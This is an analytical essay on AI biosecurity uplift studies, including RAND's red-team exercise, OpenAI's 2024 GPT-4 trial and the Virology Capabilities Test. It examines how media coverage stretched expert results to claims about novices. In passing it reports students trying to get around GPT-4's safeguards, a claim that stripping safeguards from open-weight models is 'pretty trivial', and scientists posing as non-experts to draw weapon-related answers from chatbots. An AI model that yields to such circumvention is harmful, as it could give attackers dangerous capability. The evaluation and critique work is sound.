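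Yet between these two passages, the NTIA report states without qualification that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with the internet. Its note cites no uplift study, only a possible counterexample from protein research, so readers can't tell whether the claim rests on RAND's exercise. If it does, it applies a result about mixed teams to everyone, because the main teams were supposed to include someone with biology experience and the only teams of non-experts had no control group. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks, which fits the uncertain passages better than this claim.

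Meta, which released its Llama 3 models with open weights that month, had tested them itself. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an exercise in which teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional biological or chemical attack, some with the internet alone and some with Llama 3 as well. Meta found no significant uplift and judged that there was a low risk that releasing the models would "increase ecosystem risk". Its test avoids the objection that RAND did not name the models it used. But Meta still has to justify the same inference, from small teams in an exercise to everyone who might download the models, and its teams had far less time than RAND's.

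### A more careful account

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, included most of the details the others omitted. He described the 15 teams of three and noted that larger samples could have made the same differences statistically significant. He also said RAND's sentence about nonstate actors might be an overstatement, since the exercise covered only planning. He reported the high-scoring extra team and concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot.

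Even Walsh's account omits the two inexperienced teams, which bear most directly on novices, and the lighter scoring of the third. He also writes that the successful team was good at interpreting the academic literature about chatbots, but Mouton and colleagues credited its reading of biology papers. The difference matters because people without a biology background who teach themselves from biology papers are more worrying than people who are well read on chatbots.

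### How far the null result reaches

There is a reasonable case for citing the study beyond the people who took part. An organised group planning an attack might well look like RAND's main teams, with a planner, someone who knows some biology and someone good with computers. The participants had weeks to work, compared with an hour for the MIT students. The study also used four quite different scenarios, random assignment and a control group. The result is decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2023 did not give groups of this kind a large benefit, such as two points on the nine-point scale.

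One could argue that less skilled people would gain even less from a chatbot, because they are worse at using its answers. The low scores of the two inexperienced teams seem to support this, and they do show that a chatbot in 2023 did not bring those teams up to the level of the mixed ones.

But a team with a biologist already has much of what a chatbot could offer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plan's score depends only on the team's best source of biological advice. A biologist is worth 4 points, a chatbot 2, and the internet 1 for people who struggle to read the literature. Mixed teams then score 4 with or without the chatbot, while teams with no biologist double their score from 1 to 2 by using it. RAND's exercise would then find no effect among the mixed teams and low scores for the inexperienced teams with AI, which is the pattern RAND observed. A chatbot that was useless to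 everyone would produce the same pattern. Only an inexperienced team working without AI could have helped distinguish these two cases.

Some participants' remarks suggest that their skills affected how much they needed the chatbot. Members of one team told RAND that it saved time, but that they could "go into a paper and get 90 percent" of what they needed, which most people can't do. Public information may still be out of reach for someone who can't find or understand it, which weakens the argument, made by both RAND and the commission's staff, that LLMs only repeat what is already online. The high-scoring extra team is evidence on the other side, since its members had no biology background and managed well with the literature, but it was only one team and its members were professional researchers.

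The chatbots' refusals also limit the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to ordinary searching. LLM B answered more, but in small pieces, and some users had to spend time checking its answers. The null result may therefore reflect the safeguards as much as the models' knowledge. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it cheap and "pretty trivial" to remove the safeguards from recent open-weight models that were nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

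Mouton and colleagues confined their conclusion to models available in summer 2023, and views at RAND have since changed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that current models do increase the risk, and RAND (2026) now describes AI as lowering the barriers that have kept biological attacks out of reach for most actors. The 2026 announcement also distinguishes a lone individual with little expertise from a well-funded group or a state program, and proposes different defences against each. RAND's 2024 summaries had used "a nonstate actor" for both lone individuals and organised groups.

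## OpenAI's 2024 study of experts and students: does no clear effect on experts reassure about novices?

RAND put people with different skills on the same teams, so its exercise could not show which of them a chatbot helped. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published six days after RAND's report, tested trained biologists and students separately. The average gain was larger for the biologists than for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Much of the coverage merged the two groups and reported that GPT-4 gave "people" or "someone" little help.

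### Who took part, and which GPT-4 they used

The 50 experts had doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, and the 50 students had taken at least one university-level biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, which covered the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had supplied some of RAND's participants, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

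The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. Experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. OpenAI restricted it to vetted experts, so students had the standard version with its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent some time trying to get around the safeguards.

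| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research-only, without refusals | Standard, with safeguards |
| Average gain in accuracy (ten-point scale) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness (ten-point scale) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 made no clear difference to how original the answers were, how long they took or how difficult participants found the tasks.

Testing many differences at once makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each test. If the correction covered all 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two groups, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. By the usual approximation, GPT-4 would then have had to raise scores by about 1.1 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Without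 the correction, about 0.7 would have been enough. Both are large effects, and OpenAI acknowledges that its study could detect only very large ones.

A footnote in OpenAI's report adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. The footnote doesn't specify a group, but it more plausibly refers to the experts' difference of 0.88 than to the students' 0.25. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued with good reason that testing total accuracy alone was the right approach, because whether AI makes people more accurate was the obvious question from the start.

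Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to have better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. He also notes that on one task, four of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and only one of 25 without it. If five high scorers were split at random between two groups of 25, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

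### How two groups became one finding

A post on the forum LessWrong was headlined *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. OpenAI had written that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was inconclusive, so the headline presented a null result as proof of no effect. The headline also didn't mention who the participants were, but the post itself quotes OpenAI's description of both groups and their separate gains. It also warns that the study probably underestimates how much GPT-4 could help students, because they had the version with safeguards.

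News reports often missed that only experts were given an unrestricted version of GPT-4. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* correctly describes the experts and students but says half of all participants used an unrestricted version. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* makes the same mistake. The error matters most for the students, because a reader who thinks they had an unrestricted model will take their gain of 0.25 points as the most GPT-4 could have helped them. Gizmodo reports the two groups' gains separately but calls the experts' 0.88 points an "8.8% increase". That is 8.8% of the length of the scale, but for someone who would otherwise have scored 4, the increase would be 22%.

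VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* mixed up the two groups' results. It reported no significant improvement "except for a slight increase in accuracy for the student-level group". But the students' gain was not significant, and the experts' was more than three times as large. OODA Loop, a site that summarises technology and security news, repeated the sentence word for word. Readers of that sentence would conclude that GPT-4 helped beginners but not experts, the pattern that worries many policymakers and the opposite of what OpenAI observed.

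The blog post *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* gives a more alarming version. It quotes news coverage reporting that students with GPT-4 were nearly as proficient as the experts on some tasks. OpenAI did write that GPT-4 brought students up to the experts' baseline on two of the five tasks, but that baseline came from experts working without AI. The coverage also reported that GPT-4 gave "all participants" a significant advantage in total accuracy, which goes beyond the footnote.

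Other coverage generalised the result beyond the groups tested. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the gains for each group and mentions that the experts had a less restricted model. Yet it opens by stating that GPT-4 poses negligible additional risk that "a malefactor" could build a weapon, and it presents the result as an antidote to alarmism. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), a short Semafor news item, leaves out the participants and refers only to "someone".

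In an academic review, with more room than journalists had, Peppin and colleagues list the participants in a table as 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. The table keeps the groups separate, although "undergraduate" suggests people younger and less educated than the students OpenAI recruited. In the text, they pool the groups and report no significant uplift in "threat actor capability", without giving each group's gains or mentioning the two versions of GPT-4. Their overall assessment of attack planning refers only to "an actor".

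Later in the same review, Peppin and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that o1, a newer model, "can help experts with the operational planning" of reproducing a known biological threat. They discuss this under laboratory work, not alongside their conclusion about planning, though it bears directly on that conclusion for experts. They do caution that dismissing the potential for AI to increase biological risk "would be irresponsible", and they list the limited variety of participants as a weakness of the studies they reviewed.

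The pooled claim hides a difference between the experts and the students. Because the groups were the same size, the average gain in accuracy across all 100 people was about 0.57 points. That is roughly two-thirds of the experts' gain and more than twice the students'. The pooled figure also averages over two different models.

### Would a null result in experts reassure about novices?

No published source appears to argue outright that novices have nothing to gain from GPT-4 because experts gained nothing. Claims that pool the two groups come close, since half of the participants were experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites the 100 participants in a paragraph that begins "For non-experts", without mentioning that 50 of them had doctorates. The omission looks like a result of summarizing rather than a deliberate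 inference, because the same section recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

A comment under the LessWrong post comes closest to making the argument explicitly. One reader had noticed that, with the internet alone, experts did not seem to do notably better than students. Another replied that expert knowledge therefore "isn't actually helpful" for these tasks, so there is less reason to fear that AI will supply amateurs with it. This argument rests on how experts scored without AI, whereas the inference in question starts from how little they gained with it. The commenter also offered other explanations, including that the relevant knowledge may be too specialised for most biologists with doctorates to have. And on two tasks the unaided experts must have scored higher than the unaided students, because GPT-4 brought students up to the unaided experts' level.

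It is natural to infer from the lack of a clear effect on experts that the model would not help novices either. Experts can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers, so they should be able to extract whatever useful information a model has. If they gain nothing, the model may have no useful information. OpenAI's design suits this argument well because its experts had a model that did not refuse, so safeguards could not explain a null result among them.

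The main objection is that experts may already know what a novice would learn. A simple formula separates the possibilities:

*gain = K × (1 − p) × u*

Here *K* is the value, in points, of the useful information the model will provide, *p* is the share of it the person would have had anyway, and *u* is the share of the rest that the person can put to use. A gain of zero among experts could mean that *K* is zero, which would hold for novices too. It could also mean that *p* is close to 1 for experts, which implies nothing about novices. Some made-up values show how much this matters:

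| Case | K | p | u | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who already knows nearly everything | 4 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Novice using the same model | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.12 |
| Expert with more to learn | 4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Student who can use little of the advice | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Student whose model often refuses | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

In the first two rows, a gain too small for most studies to detect in experts goes with a large one in novices.

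The objection is weaker against OpenAI's study than it might seem, because even experts with doctorates in biology evidently did not know everything the tasks required. Very few participants scored 9 or 10 on any task except the one about choosing an agent.

The larger problem is that OpenAI's best estimate for experts was a gain of nearly a point, and its researchers interpreted the results as a sign that the research-only GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats. Using experts' results to reassure people about novices would require a study in which experts clearly gained little, and this study didn't show that.

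### Why the experts' larger gain is also uncertain

Marcus instead used the study as evidence that AI helps experts more than novices. He wrote that the "nonexperts" were not much of a worry, because few of them reached a high score, while experts seemed to benefit at every stage. If the pattern is real, it is somewhat reassuring about people with little training, but not about biologists.

But the difference in model versions could produce the same pattern. In the last two rows of the table, students show the same small gain, in one case because they cannot use good advice and in the other because the model's safeguards block advice they could use. Removing the safeguards would change only the second case. OpenAI's comparison cannot distinguish the two because no student had the research-only version.

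Chance could also account for the pattern. The experts' gain in accuracy exceeded the students' by 0.63 points, and a difference between two gains is harder to measure than either gain, since it carries the error of all four groups. Suppose, for illustration, that scores in each group had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be:

*0.63 ± 1.98 × 1.5 × √(4/25) ≈ −0.6 to +1.8*

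With that much spread, the data would be compatible with students having gained more than experts.

The scoring may have hidden some of what students learned. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. As Walsh points out, a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score much like someone who got everything wrong. If students made more early mistakes, GPT-4 could have taught them a lot without raising their scores.

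In-person proctors watched the experts' screens to enforce the ban on AI in the control group, and OpenAI lists that check only for experts. About half of the students used chatbots every day outside the study, and any in the control group who broke the rule would have narrowed the gap between students with and without AI. But few experts used chatbots that often, so more practice might have increased their gain from AI, although OpenAI found no effect of earlier experience on accuracy.

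OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups because its students were more educated and experienced than it had expected. Their median age was 25, and they had also received training in how to question a language model and what mistakes to expect from it.

These students had at least the equivalent of an introductory undergraduate biology course, so their results are not evidence about people who have never studied biology. OpenAI's own risk categories separate the two groups. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published six weeks before the study, rates a model as "medium" risk if it meaningfully helps existing experts create a known threat, "high" if it helps anyone with basic training, such as that introductory course, do so, and "critical" if it helps anyone at all do so.

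### Tests of novices since then

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, reports a better comparison than the January study because experts and novices had access to the same models. Researchers randomly assigned participants in both groups to the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only version without refusals. The results appear only in a chart, and the text does not define "novice". The blog Planned Obsolescence estimated from the chart that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. If those estimates are right, novices gained at least 20 percentage points, and many of them matched or passed experts who had only the internet. These results don't show that the earlier pattern was wrong in January, since the model and possibly the questions had changed, but they make it a poor basis for expecting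 novices to gain little.

The same essay argues against applying a positive result about experts to novices. OpenAI had found o1-preview significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. According to the essay, this doesn't establish whether the model could help a novice, who would probably also need coaching in the laboratory.

By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI was treating its main reasoning model as "high" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had earlier given ChatGPT Agent the same rating, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* explains that this meant there was a risk it could meaningfully help novices create dangerous agents. The rating is a precaution and not a measurement of uplift, but it makes the 2024 result for GPT-4 a poor guide to OpenAI's view of its current models.

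Testing novices directly avoids having to infer their results from those of experts, but it may not give a clear answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants standing in for novice attackers had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten used Beam, a new AI model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing one. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and the developers concluded that neither model offers material uplift to "novice threat actors".

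No group worked with the internet alone, so the trial could not measure uplift directly. The conclusion still has some support, because people who scored zero with AI could not have scored lower without it. But one of the ten Beam users scored above zero, and with a sample that small, the true proportion could be from under 1% to about 45%.

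## The virology benchmark: a comparison with experts read as a measure of what novices can do

Trials with novices are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. A company can rerun a benchmark on every new model, so much of the argument about biological risk has come to rely on benchmark scores.

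The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the most widely used benchmarks in this field. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and three other institutions released it in April 2025. It compares AI models with virologists who work without AI. Like any benchmark, it does not measure uplift, but journalists and commentators cited it almost at once as evidence of what amateurs could now do.

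### What the test compares

The VCT has 322 questions, mostly about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author, told TIME magazine that in a typical question, someone has been growing a particular virus in a particular type of cell, under stated conditions, and wants to know the most likely cause of a problem. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the test, explains that 57 virologists helped develop the questions, often from difficulties in their own experiments. They aimed for questions that would be hard to answer with a search engine.

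About three dozen virologists then took portions of the test. They answered questions in their own specialties that they had not written or reviewed, and they could use the internet but not AI or colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. TIME calls these participants "PhD-level virologists", but eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* says some were still working towards the degree.

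The scoring makes everyone look worse than they are. Each question lists between four and ten statements, as Zhang and colleagues explain, and the respondent has to identify all the correct ones. Suppose that every question has five statements, and that a respondent judges each one correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others. Then:

*score = a⁵*

On that assumption, a virologist who scores 22.1% judges 74% of the statements correctly, and o3 judges 85% correctly. These figures are rough because the real questions vary in length, but they show how a moderate advantage on each statement can double the final score.

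### From virologists to "virtually anyone"

TIME was the first to report the story, in Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The headline places the contest "in the lab", although the virologists and the models only answered questions. The opening paragraph already warns that "non-experts" could use the models to make weapons.

In the article, Chow paraphrases Donoughe as saying he is a little nervous because, for the first time, "virtually anyone has access to a non-judgmental AI virology expert". In the direct quotation that follows, Donoughe makes the narrower point that people who tried to make biological weapons in the past often failed because they lacked access to the right expertise.

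"Virtually anyone" is close to the truth about access, since these were public products, but a reader can easily take it as a claim about ability. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, does make a claim about ability in the same article, predicting that many more people "with a lot less training will be able to manage and manipulate viruses". He may be right, but nobody with less training than the experts took the test.

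Other outlets also read the comparison with experts as evidence about novices. eWeek describes the experts and their internet access accurately, then turns to what could happen "at the hands of non-experts". *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the result as a hazard because "non-experts" might misuse the models. Software wrote the entry, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

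In June 2026, The Decoder published an article headlined *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. It covers an open letter in which technology executives and scientists asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Its only evidence about virology is that AI outperforms PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. A study of novices already existed by then and would have supported the headline better than this comparison.

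The AI Frontiers commentary is harder to assess because it makes claims about several different groups. Its most defensible conclusion is that AI can help "anyone doing work with viruses" get past practical problems. Such people can describe a failed experiment and act on the reply, so applying the test results to them takes only a small inference, though an untested one. Elsewhere the writers warn of "turning amateurs into capable threat actors" and of virology skills reaching "hundreds of millions of people". Near the end they concede that no freely available model could, on its own, create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise. They also write that they have "now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk", which the test could not do because it included no AI-assisted people.

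Hong and colleagues warn that people often read benchmark scores as "predictors of utility for novices", and the VCT is one of the two benchmarks they name. METR cites the finding that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, but adds that it "remained unclear" what this meant for novices in a real laboratory.

### An expert adviser open to everyone

There is still a good argument for worrying about novices. Untrained people do not need to become virologists if an AI model can give them expert advice at any hour, for free and without asking why they want it. Most outsiders cannot follow the jargon in the published literature. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sees a stark difference between typing a question and getting a synthesised answer, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

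The number of people who might attempt an attack makes the argument stronger. AI Frontiers contrasts a few hundred virologists from top programmes with hundreds of millions of AI users. If 300 virologists and 300 million users were all equally likely to attempt an attack, which is unrealistic, and the virologists succeeded half the time, the users would produce as many successes with a success rate of one in two million. A very low success rate among novices would therefore not be reassuring on its own.

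But the commentary's claim that risk rises by "orders of magnitude" depends on how much AI changes the success rate of ordinary users, which the VCT doesn't measure. If AI doesn't change that rate, giving hundreds of millions of people access to it doesn't raise the risk.

How much an adviser can help also depends on the question. Whoever wrote a VCT question had already noticed which details mattered, named them correctly and left out the rest. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know that the cell type or the timing is relevant. A good human adviser would ask about them, but the VCT can't show whether a model would, because its questions already include the relevant details.

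Medicine offers a fairly close parallel. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios. Models do very well on standardised medical tests, but participants who used a model made no better decisions than those who relied on ordinary searches or their own judgment. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and they struggled to tell good recommendations from bad ones in the same reply.

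There is some evidence of the same problem in biology. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) read the conversations that beginners had with chatbots during the 2025 laboratory trial. They found that the models of the time did much worse with poorly written prompts, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The adviser argument is therefore probably stronger now than when the VCT appeared.

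### Is hands-on skill a barrier?

Even excellent advice might fail if laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone who already does the job. One of Olvera's examples is pipetting, or transferring small, exact amounts of liquid. It looks simple, but students sometimes need more than 50 tries to get it right.

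Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments greatly overstate this barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses. From these cases they list "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can describe each one in words. They then asked three 2024 models about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

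The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can carry out difficult chemistry. But Brent and McKelvey selected a man who succeeded, and his case does not show how many others tried and gave up. He also succeeded more than a decade before ChatGPT, so his case is better evidence that written information can be enough than that AI adds to it. Chemical synthesis also does not require keeping cells alive, as growing viruses does.

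Like the VCT, the conversations with the models don't show what novices can do. The June 2025 version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, says the models "can accurately guide users" through the work. The final version, from December, says they can already guide "motivated users" to develop weapons. The users in both versions were Brent and McKelvey, who knew enough to judge whether the answers were right. Their conversations are evidence about the quality of the instructions, and any claim about what a novice would do with those instructions is an inference.

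Part of this dispute comes from two meanings of "tacit knowledge". Donoughe told TIME that the VCT covers information that may not appear in any paper, or that experienced colleagues pass on in person. People can put this information into words, and a model that scores well on the VCT evidently has a good deal of it. Olvera's pipetting example is about manual skill, which a person has to practise whatever a chatbot tells them. The VCT results support Brent and McKelvey on unwritten information, but they are not evidence about manual skill.

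Laboratory trials can test a model's advice and a beginner's manual skill together. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly on the basis of VCT scores, and access to those models did not significantly change how many beginners completed the core tasks. This result does not prove that manual skill was the obstacle, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice.

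### What happened when novices took the test

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an experiment that tested novices, which the 2025 coverage had lacked. They gave novices questions from the VCT and seven other benchmarks, and let some participants use AI and others only the internet. They defined novices as people with "little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments" and relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds.

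Of the 57 participants, 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python. They did the coding and long-form tasks, typically one each. The other ten answered the written questions from six benchmarks, including the VCT, over two months, so all of the study's findings about novices and the VCT come from those ten people.

Most of the ten had degrees in subjects like English, film and communications, but two had studied computing, and one was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models. The participants were novices in biology but not necessarily in AI, so they may have got more from the models than other biology novices would.

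Each of the ten participants alternated between working with AI and working without it. This was sensible for such a small group because differences in ability between people largely cancel out. Participants answered 60 of the VCT questions, with two people assigned to each question.

| Who answered VCT questions | Help | Time per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Internet | Up to 90 minutes | 5.1% |
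| Virologists | Internet | 15 to 30 minutes | About 22% |
| Novices | Several AI models | Up to 90 minutes | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's o3 | No human help | Not applicable | 43.8% |

The uplift is the difference between the two novice rows, a large effect of 22.6 percentage points. If each question had five statements, as assumed earlier, the novices judged about 55% of statements correctly without AI, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 77% with it. People who had read the 2025 results as a warning about novices were right that novices would be able to use some of the models' ability, at least on written questions.

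A reader who took the benchmark as a forecast would have overestimated how much AI helped novices. Participants could use o3, which had scored 43.8% alone, so that reader would have expected a gain of nearly 39 points over the unaided novices. The actual gain was a little under three-fifths of that. The comparison is rough, because the novices answered only some of the questions and used several models. But novices with AI also scored lower than the best model alone on two other benchmarks in the study, with 25% against 49% on one and 42% against 61% on the other.

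Zhang and colleagues think participants may have trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broader academic benchmark, novices with AI did beat the best model alone, by 28% to 21%. But a few participants found some of those questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early.

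Comparing a model with experts can also be wrongly reassuring. The relevant comparison for novices is with what they can do without AI, and a model that does worse than a virologist can still do much better than that. According to METR, companies could until recently help rule out risks by pointing to benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts. But if a model scored 15% on the VCT, well below the virologists, a novice who copied its answers would still have three times the score of the unaided novices in this study.

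### Better than experts, and four times as accurate

In the study, novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the VCT, however, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and several AI models, while the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes and no AI. That is a fair way to test whether a novice with a chatbot can match the unaided experts of a few years ago, but it doesn't show how the same novice would compare with a virologist who also uses AI, as virologists now can.

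The abstract also gives novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate" than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The body of the paper labels that interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*odds = p / (1 − p)*

The adjusted accuracy without AI was about 5%, which gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, close to the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. The novices were therefore roughly three and a half times as accurate with AI, though they got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong on this combined measure. The effect is substantial, but "four times as accurate" slightly exaggerates it, and anyone quoting the abstract will repeat the exaggeration.

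The 13-hour limit often mentioned in summaries of the study applied to only one task, a multi-part virology design problem given to participants with technical backgrounds. It was also the one benchmark on which AI made no significant difference. Participants with AI averaged 53% and those without it 58%. The limit is therefore not evidence that AI helped novices through 13 hours of difficult work. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a chatbot to find and explain sources. If so, AI would matter most to people who have nobody to point them to the right paper, which fits the adviser argument.

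The study did not test whether participants could ask good questions, because specialists had already written the questions and participants could paste them into a chatbot. In the Oxford trial, people had to work out what to tell the model, and they did no better with AI than without it. This difference could explain much of the gap between the two results, although the subjects and models also differed.

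The participants also did not have to act on their answers. Zhang and colleagues call the move from digital tasks to a physical laboratory "an urgent open question". In their discussion, they nevertheless describe people with limited experience performing tasks "that once required years of formal training", such as experimental design and troubleshooting protocols. The participants answered questions and wrote code about such tasks, which is only part of performing them.

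### How others presented the novice study

Most accounts of this study identify the right group, which is an improvement on coverage of the VCT, but some overstate what the novices achieved. Scale AI, where the lead authors work, introduces the study by saying that years of biology study "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours with an LLM". But novices can match experts' scores without having the same knowledge. One participant, writing about another of the benchmarks, thought the models' explanations had helped "a little bit" but that the understanding gained "wasn't very complex". Scale AI does note further down that people would still have to turn the knowledge into real-world action.

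The one-line summary above Zhang and colleagues' abstract on the company's research site is more carefully worded, referring to a narrower barrier to "expert-level biological knowledge". The abstract itself describes AI helping novices with "biological tasks previously reserved for trained practitioners", and a reader who skips the words "in silico" in the title could picture laboratory work.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the VCT, compared with 22% for expert virologists without it, and that the latest models alone score between 55% and 61%. These figures are accurate, but the article omits the 5% that novices scored without AI, so readers cannot tell how much AI raised the novices' score.

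The paper's abstract changes the meaning of one figure. Software that classified participants' written comments found signs of difficulty with the models' safeguards in 10.4% of cases. The other 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty", which may mean only that they didn't mention the safeguards. The abstract states that 89.6% "reported little difficulty". *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the laboratory trial, states that nearly 90% "reported no difficulty". The classification was also unreliable, because it recorded refusals by AI for 22% of participants in the condition without AI.

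*From Protocol to Pipette* is otherwise one of the better accounts. It clearly separates answering questions from physical work, though it calls both studies randomised trials when the ten people who took the VCT alternated between conditions in a fixed order. It also raises the possibility, which neither study tested, that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have a trained technician or an automated laboratory carry it out. Manual skill would then matter much less, and the written results would be a better guide to what the novice could achieve.

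## Tests by trained biologists reported as a danger from amateurs

The virologists who supplied the benchmark's human scores worked without AI, but in other evidence on biological risk, specialists use the AI themselves. Some of it comes from demonstrations in which a scientist questions a chatbot and shows the answers to officials or journalists. The rest comes from AI companies' own trials, in which PhD-level biologists attempt a long written task with a new model. No amateurs took part in either, though people often worry about what the results mean for amateurs.

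### The 2023 White House demonstration

In 2023, the year of the MIT classroom exercise, Kevin Esvelt also asked ChatGPT himself to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. According to a New York Times report that the MIT Media Lab excerpted, the chatbot gave accurate instructions and outlined which raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled components in test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks.

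A layperson working alone would have lacked Esvelt's training at every step. They would have had to know what to ask and recognize when an answer was incomplete. The Times calls the instructions accurate, but a layperson would have had little way of knowing that. They would also have had to obtain the materials and handle them correctly. The components in the box were unassembled, so they still had to be put together.

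The demonstration also didn't test what Esvelt could do without ChatGPT. He is a genetic engineer and could probably have drawn up a similar list without a chatbot, so the box doesn't show how much ChatGPT helped even him. It does show that ChatGPT would answer such a request in 2023. An official who had assumed that ChatGPT would refuse or get the biology wrong had good reason to reconsider.

Readers could easily confuse this demonstration with the classroom exercise, since Esvelt was behind both. Anyone who remembers them as one event will picture untrained students filling the test tubes, which is far more alarming than what happened in either.

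### The transcripts given to The New York Times

In April 2026, the Times reported on chatbot conversations that Esvelt and other scientists had shared with it. Its headline, "A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons", correctly identified the users as scientists. The chatbots were from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Esvelt had sometimes posed as someone from outside biology, but he often played a version of himself, a scientist exploring virology.

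The scientists mostly judged the answers themselves. But SFist, a San Francisco news site that summarised the story, reports that other researchers confirmed some of Esvelt's findings. The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

The scientists also chose which conversations to share. Esvelt held some back because he thought them too dangerous, so the published examples may understate the dangerous information he got from the chatbots. But nobody reported how many attempts failed, so readers can't tell how often a chatbot gives this kind of answer to a specialist, let alone to a non-specialist.

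SFist's first sentence attributes the findings to the people the Times described, a small group of biosecurity experts who test products for AI companies. The article also reports experts' view that an attack would still require significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. Neither SFist nor the Times claims that anyone can obtain what the experts obtained. The phrase most likely to suggest this is "widely available chatbots", which accurately describes the products but not what most of their users could do with them.

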